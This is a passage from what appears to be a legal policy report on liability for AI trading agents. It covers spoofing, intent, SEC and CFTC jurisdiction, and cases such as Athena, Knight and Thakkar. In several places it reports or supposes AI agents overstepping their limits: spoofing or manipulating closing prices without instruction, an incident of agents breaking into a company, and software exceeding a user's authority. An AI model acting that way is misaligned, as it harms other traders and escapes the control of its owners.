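Holding the owners of trading software liable without proof of intent could discourage legitimate trading. A market maker whose software cancels thousands of bids an hour might post fewer of them if a jury could later call the settings unreasonable, and everyone else would get worse prices. Spoofing also differs from the defamation cases that Ayres and Balkin discuss. A false accusation harms its victim whatever the speaker intended, whereas a cancelled bid is ordinary business unless the trader never meant to honour it. If we remove intent from the offence, we need another way to distinguish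 spoofing from legitimate cancellations. Presuming that traders intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions does not provide one, because an honest market maker's cancellations are foreseeable too.

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation avoids the need to prove intent by forbidding any order likely to give false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. Traders can defend themselves by showing a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice. A similar US rule could make liability depend on whether the AI agent would have honoured its bids. It would need an act of Congress and would suit fines better than prison sentences.

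*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) takes a different approach and lists factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. As Jones Walker explains, the paper separates legal personhood from how the law assigns intent, so the AI would not need rights of its own. This could supply the missing state of mind if a court then attributed the AI's "intent" to its owner. But the owner would then be liable without having intended or known anything, which is in effect strict liability.

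In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that nonhuman legal persons, from Roman associations to modern companies, have always acted through human officeholders who could legally be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An AI agent may have no such officeholder, and calling its conduct intentional would not provide one.

### Strict liability for owners

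Congress could also make owners explicitly liable for whatever their AI agents do. The argument is that owners choose to use the software, keep its profits and can turn it off, while the traders it harms can do none of these. Liability would also reward owners for monitoring their agents, whereas an intent rule makes owners safer the less they know. Cline warns that each failed prosecution under such a rule would reward opacity. Position limits already apply without proof of fault, and Kalshi's members have agreed by contract to be responsible for their orders.

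Position limits work because anyone can count contracts. A strict rule against spoofing would need a definition that does not mention intent, so it would depend on something like the European test. It would also punish an owner whose AI agent was hijacked, unless Congress added an exception. It would treat an owner who stopped the software within an hour the same as one who let it run all week, at least in deciding whether they had broken the law.

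A milder rule would only require owners to give up the profits from manipulative trades that nobody intended. In the Senate example, the owner would return $120 and face no penalty. This rule is easier to defend, since nobody has a strong claim to keep money made from false bids. But it would do little to deter an owner who expects the CFTC to miss most small cases.

### Cline's safe harbour

Cline also proposes that the CFTC presume a careful firm had no guilty state of mind, unless there is evidence to the contrary. To qualify, a firm would document its design choices and training, monitor live trading with automatic cut-offs and human review, and report significant changes and suspicious incidents to the exchange. Cline expects the extra cost to be modest because well-run AI companies already keep such records.

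The records would be very useful to investigators, but firms would get little in return. The CFTC must already prove the firm's state of mind, so a rebuttable presumption of innocence adds little protection. A risk assessment that lists spoofing as a possible outcome could even hurt the firm, because it is good evidence that the firm knew about the danger, and a cautious lawyer might advise against writing one. A stronger reward, such as a fixed reduction in penalties, would give firms more reason to take part.

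Under the verification plan, an exchange certifying a new contract would confirm that it had reviewed the documents of every AI trader above a certain volume on that contract. But a contract has no trading volume before it is listed, so the exchange would have to review traders separately, perhaps once a year. Most private owners could not qualify anyway, because they rent a model and have no access to its training records.

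### The case for leaving the law alone

The Singapore Court of Appeal said in *Quoine* that existing law could be adapted to algorithmic trading and left any fundamental redesign to the legislature. Kalshi co-founder Luana Lopes Lara called the CFTC's existing framework for event contracts "well-designed and effective", according to Traders Union's *CFTC draws mixed industry and state feedback on prediction market rule*, but she was not discussing AI or intent.

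The legal case for this view is fairly strong. Prosecutors can prove an owner's instructions the way they proved Coscia's. A recklessness standard probably covers owners and developers who ignored test results or warnings, and an outsider who hijacks an AI agent has their own intent. Exchanges can discipline members for poor controls without proving intent. The remaining gaps are mainly the period before anyone has reason to suspect that the software is manipulating the market, and the offences that always require specific intent.

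That period could last a long time if nobody is watching. An owner who never looks at the orders might claim never to have received a warning, and carelessness alone would not make them reckless. The CFTC could answer that leaving trading software unattended for months is an extreme departure from ordinary care, and could cite the monitoring duty in Kalshi's Developer Agreement as evidence of what ordinary care requires. That argument would be convincing against a professional firm, but much less so against a customer who was told the app would take care of everything.

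## When securities law applies, and how the SEC has treated algorithms

Event contracts that depend on a single company's results may fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares and other securities. Which agency is in charge matters to the owner of an AI agent because the SEC can sometimes act even if nobody intended the trade. Some of its rules can be broken through carelessness alone, and another holds stockbrokers responsible for missing controls.

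### Contracts on a single company

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the CFTC authority over swaps but reserved "security-based swaps" for the SEC. Bradley's *Is The SEC Entering Fight Over Prediction Market Oversight?* (2026) sets out the test for whether an event contract is a security-based swap. The event must relate to a single company that has issued securities, or to the companies in a narrow index, and must be one that "directly affects the financial statements, financial condition, or financial obligations" of the company.

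Contracts on elections, games and interest rates fail the first part of the test because they do not relate to one company. Contracts about a single company are harder to classify.

| The contract pays if | Direct effect on the company's finances? | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| The company files for bankruptcy | Yes | Security-based swap |
| Quarterly revenue exceeds $90 billion | Very likely | Security-based swap |
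| A carmaker delivers 400,000 cars in a quarter | Arguable | Unclear |
| The chief executive says "tariff" on an earnings call | No | Ordinary swap |

The word "directly" is the hardest part to interpret. Car deliveries produce revenue, but how much depends on pricing, discounts and accounting rules. An exchange could even argue that a revenue figure describes a company's finances without affecting them. Under that reading, the SEC would regulate a contract on a large court judgment while the CFTC would regulate one on quarterly earnings, a result Congress is unlikely to have intended.

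Davis Polk's *SEC and CFTC consider updating derivatives classification rules for innovative financial products* uses a contract on car deliveries to show how classification affects trading. If the contract is a swap, the public can trade it on an exchange such as Kalshi. If it is a security-based swap, retail investors can buy it only on a national securities exchange, under a registration statement filed with the SEC. Misclassifying the contract would mostly be a problem for the exchange that listed it, since customers have no practical way to check the classification.

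The classification may also change which insider trading rules apply. Under the CEA, a business can generally trade on its own plans. Under securities law, a company's officers must disclose what they know or refrain from trading the company's shares, because they owe a duty to the shareholders. It is unsettled whether that duty protects someone who buys a contract on the company's revenue but owns no shares.

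### What the two agencies have decided so far

In September 2025 the heads of the SEC and the CFTC promised to work together to provide clarity on event contracts, including those based on securities. CFTC chairman Michael Selig then planned a joint interpretation distinguishing swaps from security-based swaps, according to Mondaq's *Why Can't We Be Friends?* In March 2026 the agencies signed a memorandum on sharing data and coordinating enforcement and product reviews, according to Particle News' *SEC and CFTC Seal Oversight Pact as CFTC Opens Prediction‑Markets Rulemaking*.

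On 18 June 2026 the SEC and CFTC asked the public where the line between their jurisdictions should be. Seward & Kissel's *Prediction Markets and the Security-Based Swap Question* reports that the agencies acknowledged uncertainty over whether certain event contracts are swaps, security-based swaps, a mixture, or none of these. They also raised "alternative compliance", which Carlton Fields' *SEC and CFTC Consider Status of Event Contracts and Other Innovative Products* describes as letting a firm satisfy one agency by following the other's similar rules. That would spare exchanges some duplication, but it would not determine which agency's fraud provisions apply to a disputed trade.

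The SEC took its most concrete step on 13 October, when it let Cboe, a securities exchange, list yes-or-no options on figures that companies report. The options cover 23 companies and pay $1, according to *SEC Approves Cboe Binary Options on 23 Companies' KPIs* (Tupikova, 2026). They closely resemble event contracts, but the SEC approved them as securities. SEC chairman Paul Atkins stressed in his *Statement on the Commission's Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026) that the order covers only these options and does not rule out CFTC jurisdiction over contracts that use the same figures but are "structured to fall under the CFTC's jurisdiction".

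Atkins's statement allows a role for both agencies, but a contract's structure does not settle every question of jurisdiction. If an exchange structures its contract as a swap, the Dodd-Frank test still applies, and the result depends on the event. *Prediction Markets and Regulation by Non-Enforcement*, published on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, argues that some prediction products are probably securities already, and that the two agencies have to decide jointly which are security-based swaps.

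The SEC is monitoring prediction markets for fraud and insider trading and is particularly concerned about contracts on corporate earnings, according to *SEC eyes enforcement action over prediction market insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026).

An owner may not know in advance which law will govern a trade, because that can depend on which exchange the AI agent picks. Suppose the owner tells the agent to bet on strong iPhone sales at the best price available. If the agent finds that price at Cboe, the order goes through a stockbroker and securities law applies. If it finds a similar contract at a CFTC-regulated exchange, the order may go directly to the exchange under the CEA.

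### The SEC's rules on fraud and manipulation

Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 is the specific ban on manipulation. The SEC has to show that the trader:

1. made a series of transactions in a security;
2. created actual or apparent active trading, or moved the price; and
3. did so for the purpose of inducing others to buy or sell.

Section 10(b) is broader. It bans manipulative and deceptive devices in connection with buying or selling a security, and Congress later copied its wording into the CEA. Rule 10b-5 specifically bans schemes to defraud, misleading statements and deceptive practices. Recklessness satisfies the rule's state-of-mind requirement, as it does under the CFTC's version.

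Securities law has no separate offence of spoofing, and the SEC treats it as manipulation. Defendants need not be professional traders. In December 2025 the SEC settled with Artur Khachatryan, a California medical resident, over orders he allegedly never meant to execute. Securities Docket's *SEC Files Settled Enforcement Action Against Medical Resident for Spoofing* reports that he placed them outside regular hours, when trading was thin, and gained about $373,885 over two years.

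The SEC can also bring cases over some false statements without proving even recklessness. Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 covers fraud by people who sell securities. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that two of its three parts require only negligence, including the one that forbids obtaining money through an untrue statement about an important fact.

This could matter a great deal for AI agents that post in public. Suppose an agent makes the same kind of mistake as in the governor example, but about a phone maker whose shares it holds. It posts that the company has won a huge order and sells after the price jumps. Even if the owner was not reckless, the SEC has a case under section 17(a) if a careful owner would have checked the posts or kept the software off social media. The provision covers only offers and sales, so the SEC cannot use it against an agent that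 talks a price down in order to buy.

### Whether purpose alone can make real trades illegal

A spoof order misleads people because the trader intends to cancel it. A completed purchase is harder to call deceptive, since the buyer actually paid the price and owns the shares. Courts disagree about whether a bad purpose alone makes such a trade manipulative.

In *Santa Fe v. Green* (1977), the Supreme Court described manipulation as practices "intended to mislead investors by artificially affecting market activity" (quoted in Carberry, Little and Pell, 2014, *SEC Announces First-Ever Market Manipulation Case Against High-Frequency Trading Firm*). The paper also cites *ATSI v. Shaar Fund* (2007), in which the federal appeals court in New York looked for a "false pricing signal", meaning a price that investors wrongly believe market forces have set.

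The federal appeals court in Washington takes the view most favourable to the SEC. In *Markowski v. SEC* (2001) it held that real bids and trades can be manipulative solely because of the trader's purpose. In *Koch v. SEC* (2015) it applied this to an investment adviser who had bought thinly traded bank shares late in the day to raise their closing prices. The appeals court in Philadelphia required more than purpose in *GFL Advantage Fund v. Colkitt* (2001). A lender had sold a company's shares short, which tended to push the price down. The court held that the sales were lawful unless the lender had also done something to put false information into the market.

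The case for the Washington view is that a purchase made only to move a price misleads other investors as a lie would, because they take the price as evidence of what somebody thinks the shares are worth, and the buyer had no such opinion. The objection is that two traders can place identical orders and only one breaks the law, depending on what a jury believes about why each one traded.

For an AI agent, the disagreement between *Koch* and *Colkitt* matters most if the owner gave an improper instruction. An owner who tells the agent to "keep buying until the shares close above $50" has given the trades a manipulative purpose, and under *Koch* the SEC needs to prove little else. Under *Colkitt*, the owner can point out that every purchase was genuine. If the agent made the same purchases through a learned strategy, and nobody intended or expected them, the SEC loses under either decision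 because both require a guilty state of mind.

### Athena's algorithm for moving closing prices

The SEC's first manipulation case against a high-frequency trading firm involved real trades of this kind. Athena Capital Research was a small New York firm that managed about $40 million. From June to December 2009, according to the SEC (2014), it used an algorithm code-named Gravy to push the closing prices of Nasdaq shares in its own favour.

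Nasdaq sets closing prices in an auction at 4 p.m. At 3:50, it starts announcing which shares have more buyers than sellers for the auction, or the reverse. According to Mayer Brown's *US SEC Brings First Enforcement Action For Market Manipulation Through High-Frequency Trading* (2014), when a share had too many buyers, Athena placed an order to sell it in the auction. Athena then bought shares in ordinary trading before the close to fill that order.

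That much was legal. A firm that fills the gap between buyers and sellers performs a service, and it has to get the shares from somewhere. The problem was that Gravy did much of the buying in the last two seconds, in amounts large enough to drive up the price at which Athena was about to sell.

In a hypothetical example, a share trades at $20.00, and Athena has agreed to sell 10,000 shares in the auction. It buys 10,000 in the final seconds at an average of $20.02, which pushes the price to $20.05. The auction closes at that price, so Athena makes three cents a share, or $300. If its buying had not moved the price, it would have bought and sold at $20.00 and made nothing.

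Athena's trades made up more than 70% of Nasdaq's volume in the affected shares in those last seconds. Other algorithms, called Collars, gave Athena's auction orders priority, and more than 98% of those orders were at least partly filled as a result. Buying so heavily before the auction would otherwise have been risky.

The internal messages made the case much easier to prove. After Gravy had bought only about a quarter of its target and the price hadn't moved, a manager wrote to colleagues, "make sure we always do our gravy with enough size." Others called the strategy "owning the game." When Nasdaq sent an automated alert about suspicious orders near the close, the chief technology officer forwarded it and wrote, "Let's make sure we don't kill the golden goose."

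Athena paid a $1 million penalty in October 2014 without admitting or denying that it had broken section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5. Because it settled, no court decided whether its real purchases were fraud or tested a defence based on *Colkitt*. Carberry and colleagues note that about five years passed between the trades and the charges. Few of the records needed to re-run a language-model agent would survive that long.

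A learning program rewarded for its trades around the close could find Athena's method on its own, because buying late and in large amounts earns the reward. The SEC would then have no messages like Athena's to quote.

A trader could also buy shares to move a stock index and win an event contract on its closing level, just as a trader could use bitcoin trades to win a bitcoin contract. The CFTC may regulate the contract, but the SEC could pursue the share purchases however the contract is classified, because shares are securities.

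### Knight's forgotten code

Knight Capital, a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, did not intend what its software did on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the accident back nine years.

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers that sent orders to the market.
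2. In 2005 it moved the counter that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete. It did not retest the old code.
3. In late July 2012 it installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
4. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them.
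5. When the market opened at 9:30, the switch activated Power Peg on the eighth server. With no working counter, it kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already filled.
6. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to do the same.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million. The trading also affected other investors, since the prices of 37 of the stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

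The SEC accused Knight of violating Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, rather than of manipulation. It had adopted the rule in 2010 and, according to the SEC (2013), had never enforced it before. The rule requires a stockbroker with access to the market to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. The controls must block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as obvious errors and duplicates. The stockbroker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

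Knight had put its controls in the wrong places. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not linked to any system that could stop an order. The main monitoring screen relied on a person to notice problems and did not display the limits. Nine months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data, and it had fixed only that fault.

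Knight paid a $12 million penalty, 12 times Athena's, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC called the violations wilful, which it said means only that "the person charged with the duty knows what he is doing". A violation can be wilful even if nobody intended the trades or knew that they broke a rule. The SEC also found that Knight had violated the short-selling rules by not marking its accidental short sales as short or arranging to borrow the shares, even though its staff did not know they were making those sales.

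### A customer's AI agent under the market access rule

In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* (September 2026), Joseph Hall, a lawyer at Davis Polk, asked what could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime. He was responding to the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company without human instruction. The existing market access rule is a partial answer, because it lets the SEC penalise a stockbroker for a missing control regardless of what anyone meant the software to do.

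The rule also covers customers who direct their own trading through a stockbroker's connection, so it applies when a customer's orders come from an AI agent. Suppose a customer tells a language-model agent to buy ten shares. The connection drops, the agent concludes that the order failed, and it sends the order 40 more times in a minute. The stockbroker has broken the rule if it has no control designed to catch duplicates, but probably hasn't if it has a sensible control that misses an unusual pattern, because the rule requires controls to be reasonably designed, not perfect.

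The rule requires stockbrokers to limit market access to "persons and accounts" that they have approved, so it doesn't matter that software is not a person, as long as the account is approved. The controls must also generally be under the stockbroker's "direct and exclusive control", so a spending limit that the owner writes into the AI agent's prompt, or that a developer builds into the product, does not count towards the stockbroker's compliance.

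The rule works less well against manipulation, because small false bids can pass every check on size and credit. The stockbroker must send its surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades, but these reports leave out spoof orders, which the trader cancels before they can trade. Other supervision duties partly fill this gap.

The market access rule applies only to stockbrokers, so the owner of an AI agent is not liable under it. It also does not apply to contracts on a CFTC exchange, where the CFTC has its own rules on controls. If someone's AI agent bets on a company's reported sales at Cboe, the order therefore goes through a stockbroker with a legal duty to catch runaway orders. A direct member of Kalshi can place a similar bet without going through a broker.

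### Current SEC and FINRA positions on AI agents

In 2023, the SEC proposed a rule on AI that would have required stockbrokers and investment advisers to eliminate conflicts of interest in their use of predictive analytics. It was worried about apps that learn to nudge customers into trades that profit the firm. The industry objected that the rule would cover almost any software, even a spreadsheet, and the SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. The rule would have done little to regulate an AI agent supplied by a customer, because it concerned the firm's interests and not the customer's software.

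On 23 June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC for its views on AI agents that trade for retail investors (Foster and Sherman, 2026). They also asked whether existing law is sufficient or Congress needs to act, according to Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026). Less than a month earlier, Robinhood had let customers hand brokerage accounts to AI agents, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* The SEC still appears to have no rule written specifically for such agents, so its general rules apply.

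The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that regulates stockbrokers under SEC supervision, has given more detailed guidance. Its annual report for 2026 was the first to discuss the risks of AI agents, according to Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). In January FINRA listed "trade execution agents", which devise strategies and carry out trades, among the types of agent that firms were exploring (*Emerging Trend in GenAI*). Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* summarises its main worries, including software that exceeds the user's authority and decisions that nobody can reconstruct afterwards. None of this created new duties; the existing rules are "technology neutral" and continue to apply, according to FINRA's *Agentic AI Graphic* (2026).

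The report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026, is more specific. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026) says that a quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year before. FINRA suggests that firms keep detailed activity logs, have clear authority to shut an AI agent down, and give agents no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. The last suggestion makes sense for an assistant that summarises research for a firm's staff, but it cannot work for a customer's trading software, which needs trading access. Firms that offer such software have to rely on the logs, the shutdown authority and the market access controls.

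FINRA has an older rule for people who build trading software. Since January 2017, it has required employees of its member firms to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for trading shares, or if they supervise that work day to day. FINRA wanted at least one person to understand both the code and the trading rules. The rule doesn't apply outside member firms, so an engineer at an AI company whose model trades for thousands of Robinhood customers doesn't have to register, and neither does a programmer who sells a trading bot online.

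## Deciding whether the developer or seller is also liable

FINRA's registration rule applies only to its member firms, but the CEA applies to everyone, including programmers who have never placed a trade. Whether a developer shares the owner's liability depends mainly on what the developer knew about the trading.

A custom programmer writes a trading program to one customer's specification. A seller offers the same ready-made AI agent to anyone who pays. A model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, supplies a general language model that some customers use for trading.

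| Developer | Knows the customer's plan | Sees the orders | Can stop the trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom programmer | Usually, from the specification | In tests, but rarely after delivery | Rarely after delivery |
| Seller | Knows the product, but not each customer's plan | Only if it runs the software for customers | Only if it runs the software for customers |
| Model company | Only what the prompts reveal | Sees orders the model writes, but not what happens to them | Can cut off a customer, unless the model is downloadable |

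A seller's position can change if it adds a feature at one large client's request, because it may then know as much about that client's plan as a custom programmer would.

### Aiding and abetting

Section 13(a) of the CEA makes anyone who "willfully aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces, or procures" a violation as liable as the person who commits it. In *Damato v. Hermanson* (1998), a suit by investors, the federal appeals court in Chicago held that the helper must have:

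1. known that the other person intended to break the law;
2. intended to further the violation; and
3. done something to help.

Carelessness is therefore not enough to make a developer liable under Section 13(a). Someone must also have committed the violation that the developer helped with. If an AI agent spoofs and no human intended it, the owner has not committed spoofing, so the developer cannot have aided it. Section 13(a) is least useful to the CFTC when nobody expected the software to act as it did.

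If a developer hides a spoofing routine in a product and sells it to unsuspecting customers, their innocence does not protect the developer. The developer has "willfully caused" the false bids, which the same section also covers.

### The Thakkar cases

The government has tested these rules in a case against a developer of custom trading software, Jitesh Thakkar. Thakkar was president of Edge Financial Technologies, an Illinois company with no more than four programmers. Navinder Singh Sarao, a London day trader who pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, had commissioned trading software from the company.

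Sarao wanted to display large orders in stock index futures without trading them. Edge wrote a function called Back-of-Book, which worked in two ways, according to the *Consent Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2020) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois. First, it kept his orders at the end of the queue. The exchange filled the earliest orders at each price first and treated any order that grew as a new one. If Sarao was bidding for 200 contracts and other traders added bids for 50 at the same price, the function cut his bid to 199 and immediately raised it back to 200, which moved it behind the other 50. Second, it cancelled his whole order as soon as anyone traded with any of it.

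Sarao could therefore place large false orders close to the best price, where they looked most genuine, with little risk of having to honour them. He used the function from January to October 2013.

Federal prosecutors charged Thakkar in January 2018. The indictment charged him with conspiracy and two counts of spoofing, on 25 February and 8 March 2013, according to the Department of Justice. Thakkar had not placed the orders himself, so the spoofing counts depended on whether he had aided Sarao.

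Partway through the trial in Chicago in April 2019, the judge acquitted Thakkar of conspiracy because the prosecution had no evidence of an agreement between the two men, according to Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019). The jury deliberated on the other counts for more than a day without reaching a verdict. Ten of the 12 jurors reportedly wanted to acquit. Perkins Coie's *Novel Spoofing Case Against Software Developer Ends in Mistrial* describes Thakkar's knowledge as the central issue. Prosecutors decided against a second trial, and the judge permanently dismissed the case on 23 April, according to Law360's *USA v. Thakkar*.

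The CFTC had sued Thakkar and Edge in the same month as the criminal charges. In *Release Number 7689-18*, it alleged that both had understood what Sarao would do with the function. The civil case continued after the criminal one ended, and the court refused Thakkar's request to decide it in his favour without a trial, as Nikolova reported in *Software developer accused of aiding spoofing scheme fails to secure summary judgment*.

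Edge settled in September 2020 without admitting or denying the findings. It gave up the $24,200 it had gained and, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2020), paid a $48,400 penalty. The order permanently barred Edge from selling or keeping the software and banned it from programming for futures traders for two years. It named only Edge as a defendant and did not require Thakkar to pay anything. In the CFTC's *Release Number 8243-20*, the agency's enforcement director called the matter a "case of first impression" and promised to bring similar charges against others.

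### What a developer has to know

No judge or jury decided after a trial whether Thakkar or Edge had the necessary knowledge. The criminal jury had to be sure beyond reasonable doubt. In the civil case, the CFTC needed to show only that its account was more likely true than not, but it settled and never had to do so.

The order shows what evidence the CFTC considers sufficient. Edge's staff exchanged emails with Sarao, spoke to him by phone and watched him place orders in a simulator while he explained how he wanted the software to react. They wrote in their specification that he "doesn't want to be hit" on these orders, meaning he did not want anyone to trade with them. The CFTC found that Edge actually knew Sarao planned to spoof, and used the phrase "knew or should have known" only about how other traders would react.

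A custom programmer who receives a similar request should ask what the feature is for, because it is hard to think of an honest reason to want a large bid that always stays last in the queue and disappears at the first trade. A credible written explanation would help if the programmer later had to defend the work, but building the feature without asking could look like wilful blindness.

Hartman, a derivatives lawyer, says people in the industry had not understood that spoofing liability might extend beyond traders and their firms. WatersTechnology's *The Jitesh Thakkar Case* warned that such cases would have a chilling effect on financial technology developers. That worry is reasonable for a programmer who builds an ordinary order tool, but less persuasive for one who has watched the customer demonstrate the scheme.

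### Aiding and abetting by sellers and model companies

Sellers and model companies rarely have such conversations with customers. Two Supreme Court decisions make it hard to hold them liable merely because they know some customers misuse the product. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Court held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack by letting the group behind it use their services like anyone else. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), it rejected a claim that gun makers had aided trafficking by continuing to supply dealers who sold to traffickers. Neither case involved the CEA, but both applied general aiding-and-abetting principles that courts also use under section 13(a).

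A seller with 5,000 subscribers is probably not liable merely because it knows from news reports that a few of them spoof. The case against it is stronger if the product has a setting called "show size, pull before fill", because the seller has then given every subscriber what Edge gave Sarao. The case is also stronger if Kalshi sends the seller evidence against a particular subscriber and the seller keeps adjusting that subscriber's strategy.

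A model company is even further removed. A language model that writes spoofing code on request has helped the customer, but the CFTC would have to show that someone at the company knew of the plan and meant to further it. Section 13(a) does not let the agency treat the model's "understanding" of the request as the company's knowledge.

### Control persons

Under section 13(b), the control-person provision, the CFTC must show that the person in control lacked good faith or knowingly induced someone else's violation. Private claimants cannot use the provision.

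This provision is most useful within a company. If two engineers knowingly build a spoofing tool and their company is liable as an aider, the CFTC can pursue the chief executive who had the power to stop them. Under *Monieson*, poor supervision may be enough to make the executive liable.

The control-person provision seldom makes a developer liable for a customer's violations. A custom programmer who delivers the code and a company that rents out a model cannot control what the customer does next. A seller that runs the AI agent itself and chooses trades without consulting the customer is closer to having control. If the seller's software takes a customer over a position limit, the customer has committed a violation even without knowing it. The CFTC could argue that the seller controlled the customer's trading and, if the seller had ignored repeated warnings about the limit, did not act in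 good faith. This argument is untested because the provision refers to controlling a person, and the seller controls only that person's trades.

### When a seller must register as an advisor

A seller who doesn't know about any manipulation can also break the law by failing to register. The CEA defines a commodity trading advisor as someone who, for compensation or profit, is in the business of advising others on trading futures, options or swaps. The advice can come through electronic media, so software counts. Advice on event contracts is covered if the contracts are swaps.

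A programmer who does custom work for one or two clients can usually rely on an exemption for advisors who have advised no more than 15 people in the past 12 months and do not present themselves to the public as advisors. A company that develops AI models is probably not in the business of trading advice just because its chatbot will discuss the Federal Reserve, but selling a product specifically for trading could change that.

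For a seller with thousands of customers, the important exemption from registration is Regulation 4.14(a)(9), which covers impersonal advice. It applies only if the seller does not direct clients' accounts or tailor its advice to particular clients' positions or circumstances. The CFTC adopted the exemption in 2000, after a federal judge in Washington held in *Taucher v. Born* (1999) that requiring publishers of newsletters and trading software to register violated their freedom of speech.

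Later that year, the federal appeals court in New York took a stricter view of software in *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000). The company sold a program called Recurrence that signaled when customers should buy and sell currency futures, and advertised that they should follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court held that such signals were not protected as ordinary speech, because they were meant to work "without the intercession of the mind or the will of the recipient". An AI agent that places its own orders leaves even less to the customer's judgment than Recurrence did.

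How the seller delivers the product therefore matters:

- **A downloadable program with the same rules for everyone** is likely to qualify as impersonal advice. The customer runs it, and the seller never touches the account.
- **An AI agent on the seller's servers that holds the customer's API key** is unlikely to qualify. CFTC regulations define directing an account as having authority to trade for a client without the client's specific authorisation, which is what the customer has bought.
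- **A downloadable AI agent that reads the customer's balance and positions before choosing trades** is the hard case. The software tailors its decisions to the customer, but the seller may never learn what it decided.

The CFTC does not appear to have resolved the last case. Such a seller might argue that it sells a tool and gives no advice, while the agency could reply that the seller advertises tailored decisions.

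Failure to register requires no guilty state of mind, so it is the easiest charge to prove against a seller whose AI agent manipulated a market without being told to. However, the penalty would be for operating without registration, whether or not anyone had spoofed. Sellers exempt from registration must still follow the CFTC's advertising rule, Regulation 4.41, which requires a prescribed warning on simulated trading results.

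### Kalshi's limits on third-party software

Registration with the CFTC would not give a seller the right to connect to Kalshi. Clause 3.2 of Kalshi's Developer Agreement (version 1.1) forbids API users from "facilitating trading or account creation by other members" or inducing them to enter their Kalshi passwords on another site. Clause 3.7 forbids sublicensing the API to a third party.

Read literally, clause 3.2 rules out both a service that uses its own API access to trade for subscribers and an AI agent that opens accounts for them. A seller needs a separate agreement with Kalshi, like Public's, or must stay out of the connection between its subscribers and Kalshi.

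A downloadable program may achieve this, since each customer uses their own key for their own trading. But the agreement also binds a seller who connects to the API even once to test the product. Kalshi could then argue that the seller was facilitating other members' trading. The seller would answer that clause 3 regulates how people use the API, and that the seller used it only for testing.

Besides ending a seller's access for a breach, Kalshi can inspect any records related to the seller's use of the API, which could help an investigator who needs the tool logs. The seller must also indemnify Kalshi against third-party claims arising from its "Application or business", so if an injured trader sues Kalshi over the software, Kalshi can try to make the seller pay. The seller makes these promises only to Kalshi, so the trader cannot enforce clause 3.2, and the CFTC cannot fine a seller merely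 for breaking it.

### What model companies' terms say about trading

Model companies also restrict trading by contract, though less specifically. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbade customers from automating high-stakes decisions about "financial activities" without human review. Anthropic's consumer terms that year forbade users from relying on Claude to buy or sell securities or for advice about derivatives. Anthropic sells Claude to financial firms under different terms.

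An owner who lets a language model trade unattended may have broken such terms. It is unclear whether a $20 bet on the weather is "high-stakes", but putting $20,000 into Fed contracts overnight probably is. The company can close the customer's account for a breach and cite the breach if the customer sues over trading losses. OpenAI's terms also limit most claims to the greater of $100 or the fees from the past 12 months.

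The company's terms do not bind the trader on the other side of the order, who never agreed to them. That trader may even be able to use a ban on unattended trading as evidence that the company foresaw the risk. The company will cite the same ban as evidence that it took care. That argument will be more convincing if the company enforced the ban than if it ran advertisements showing the model trading.

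### Negligence and product liability

Suppose nobody told the AI agent in the Senate example to spoof. The trader who paid $0.46 each for 2,000 contracts worth $0.40 each has lost $120. An aiding-and-abetting claim would fail because no human committed spoofing, so the trader might instead sue the model company under ordinary state law.

In a negligence claim, the trader would have to show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the loss. Foreseeability helps to establish the duty, but it may not be enough when the only harm is lost money. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court refused compensation to businesses that lost customers when a gas leak emptied the neighbourhood, because they had suffered no injury or property damage. Courts fear that such liability would have no limit. A false bid, for example, can change the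 price for everyone who trades that contract.

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer over a defective product, in some cases without proving carelessness. To show that a design is defective, the claimant usually has to show that a safer design was feasible. Byrd's simulated trader stopped spoofing after a change in training and still made money, which is the kind of evidence a claimant would need.

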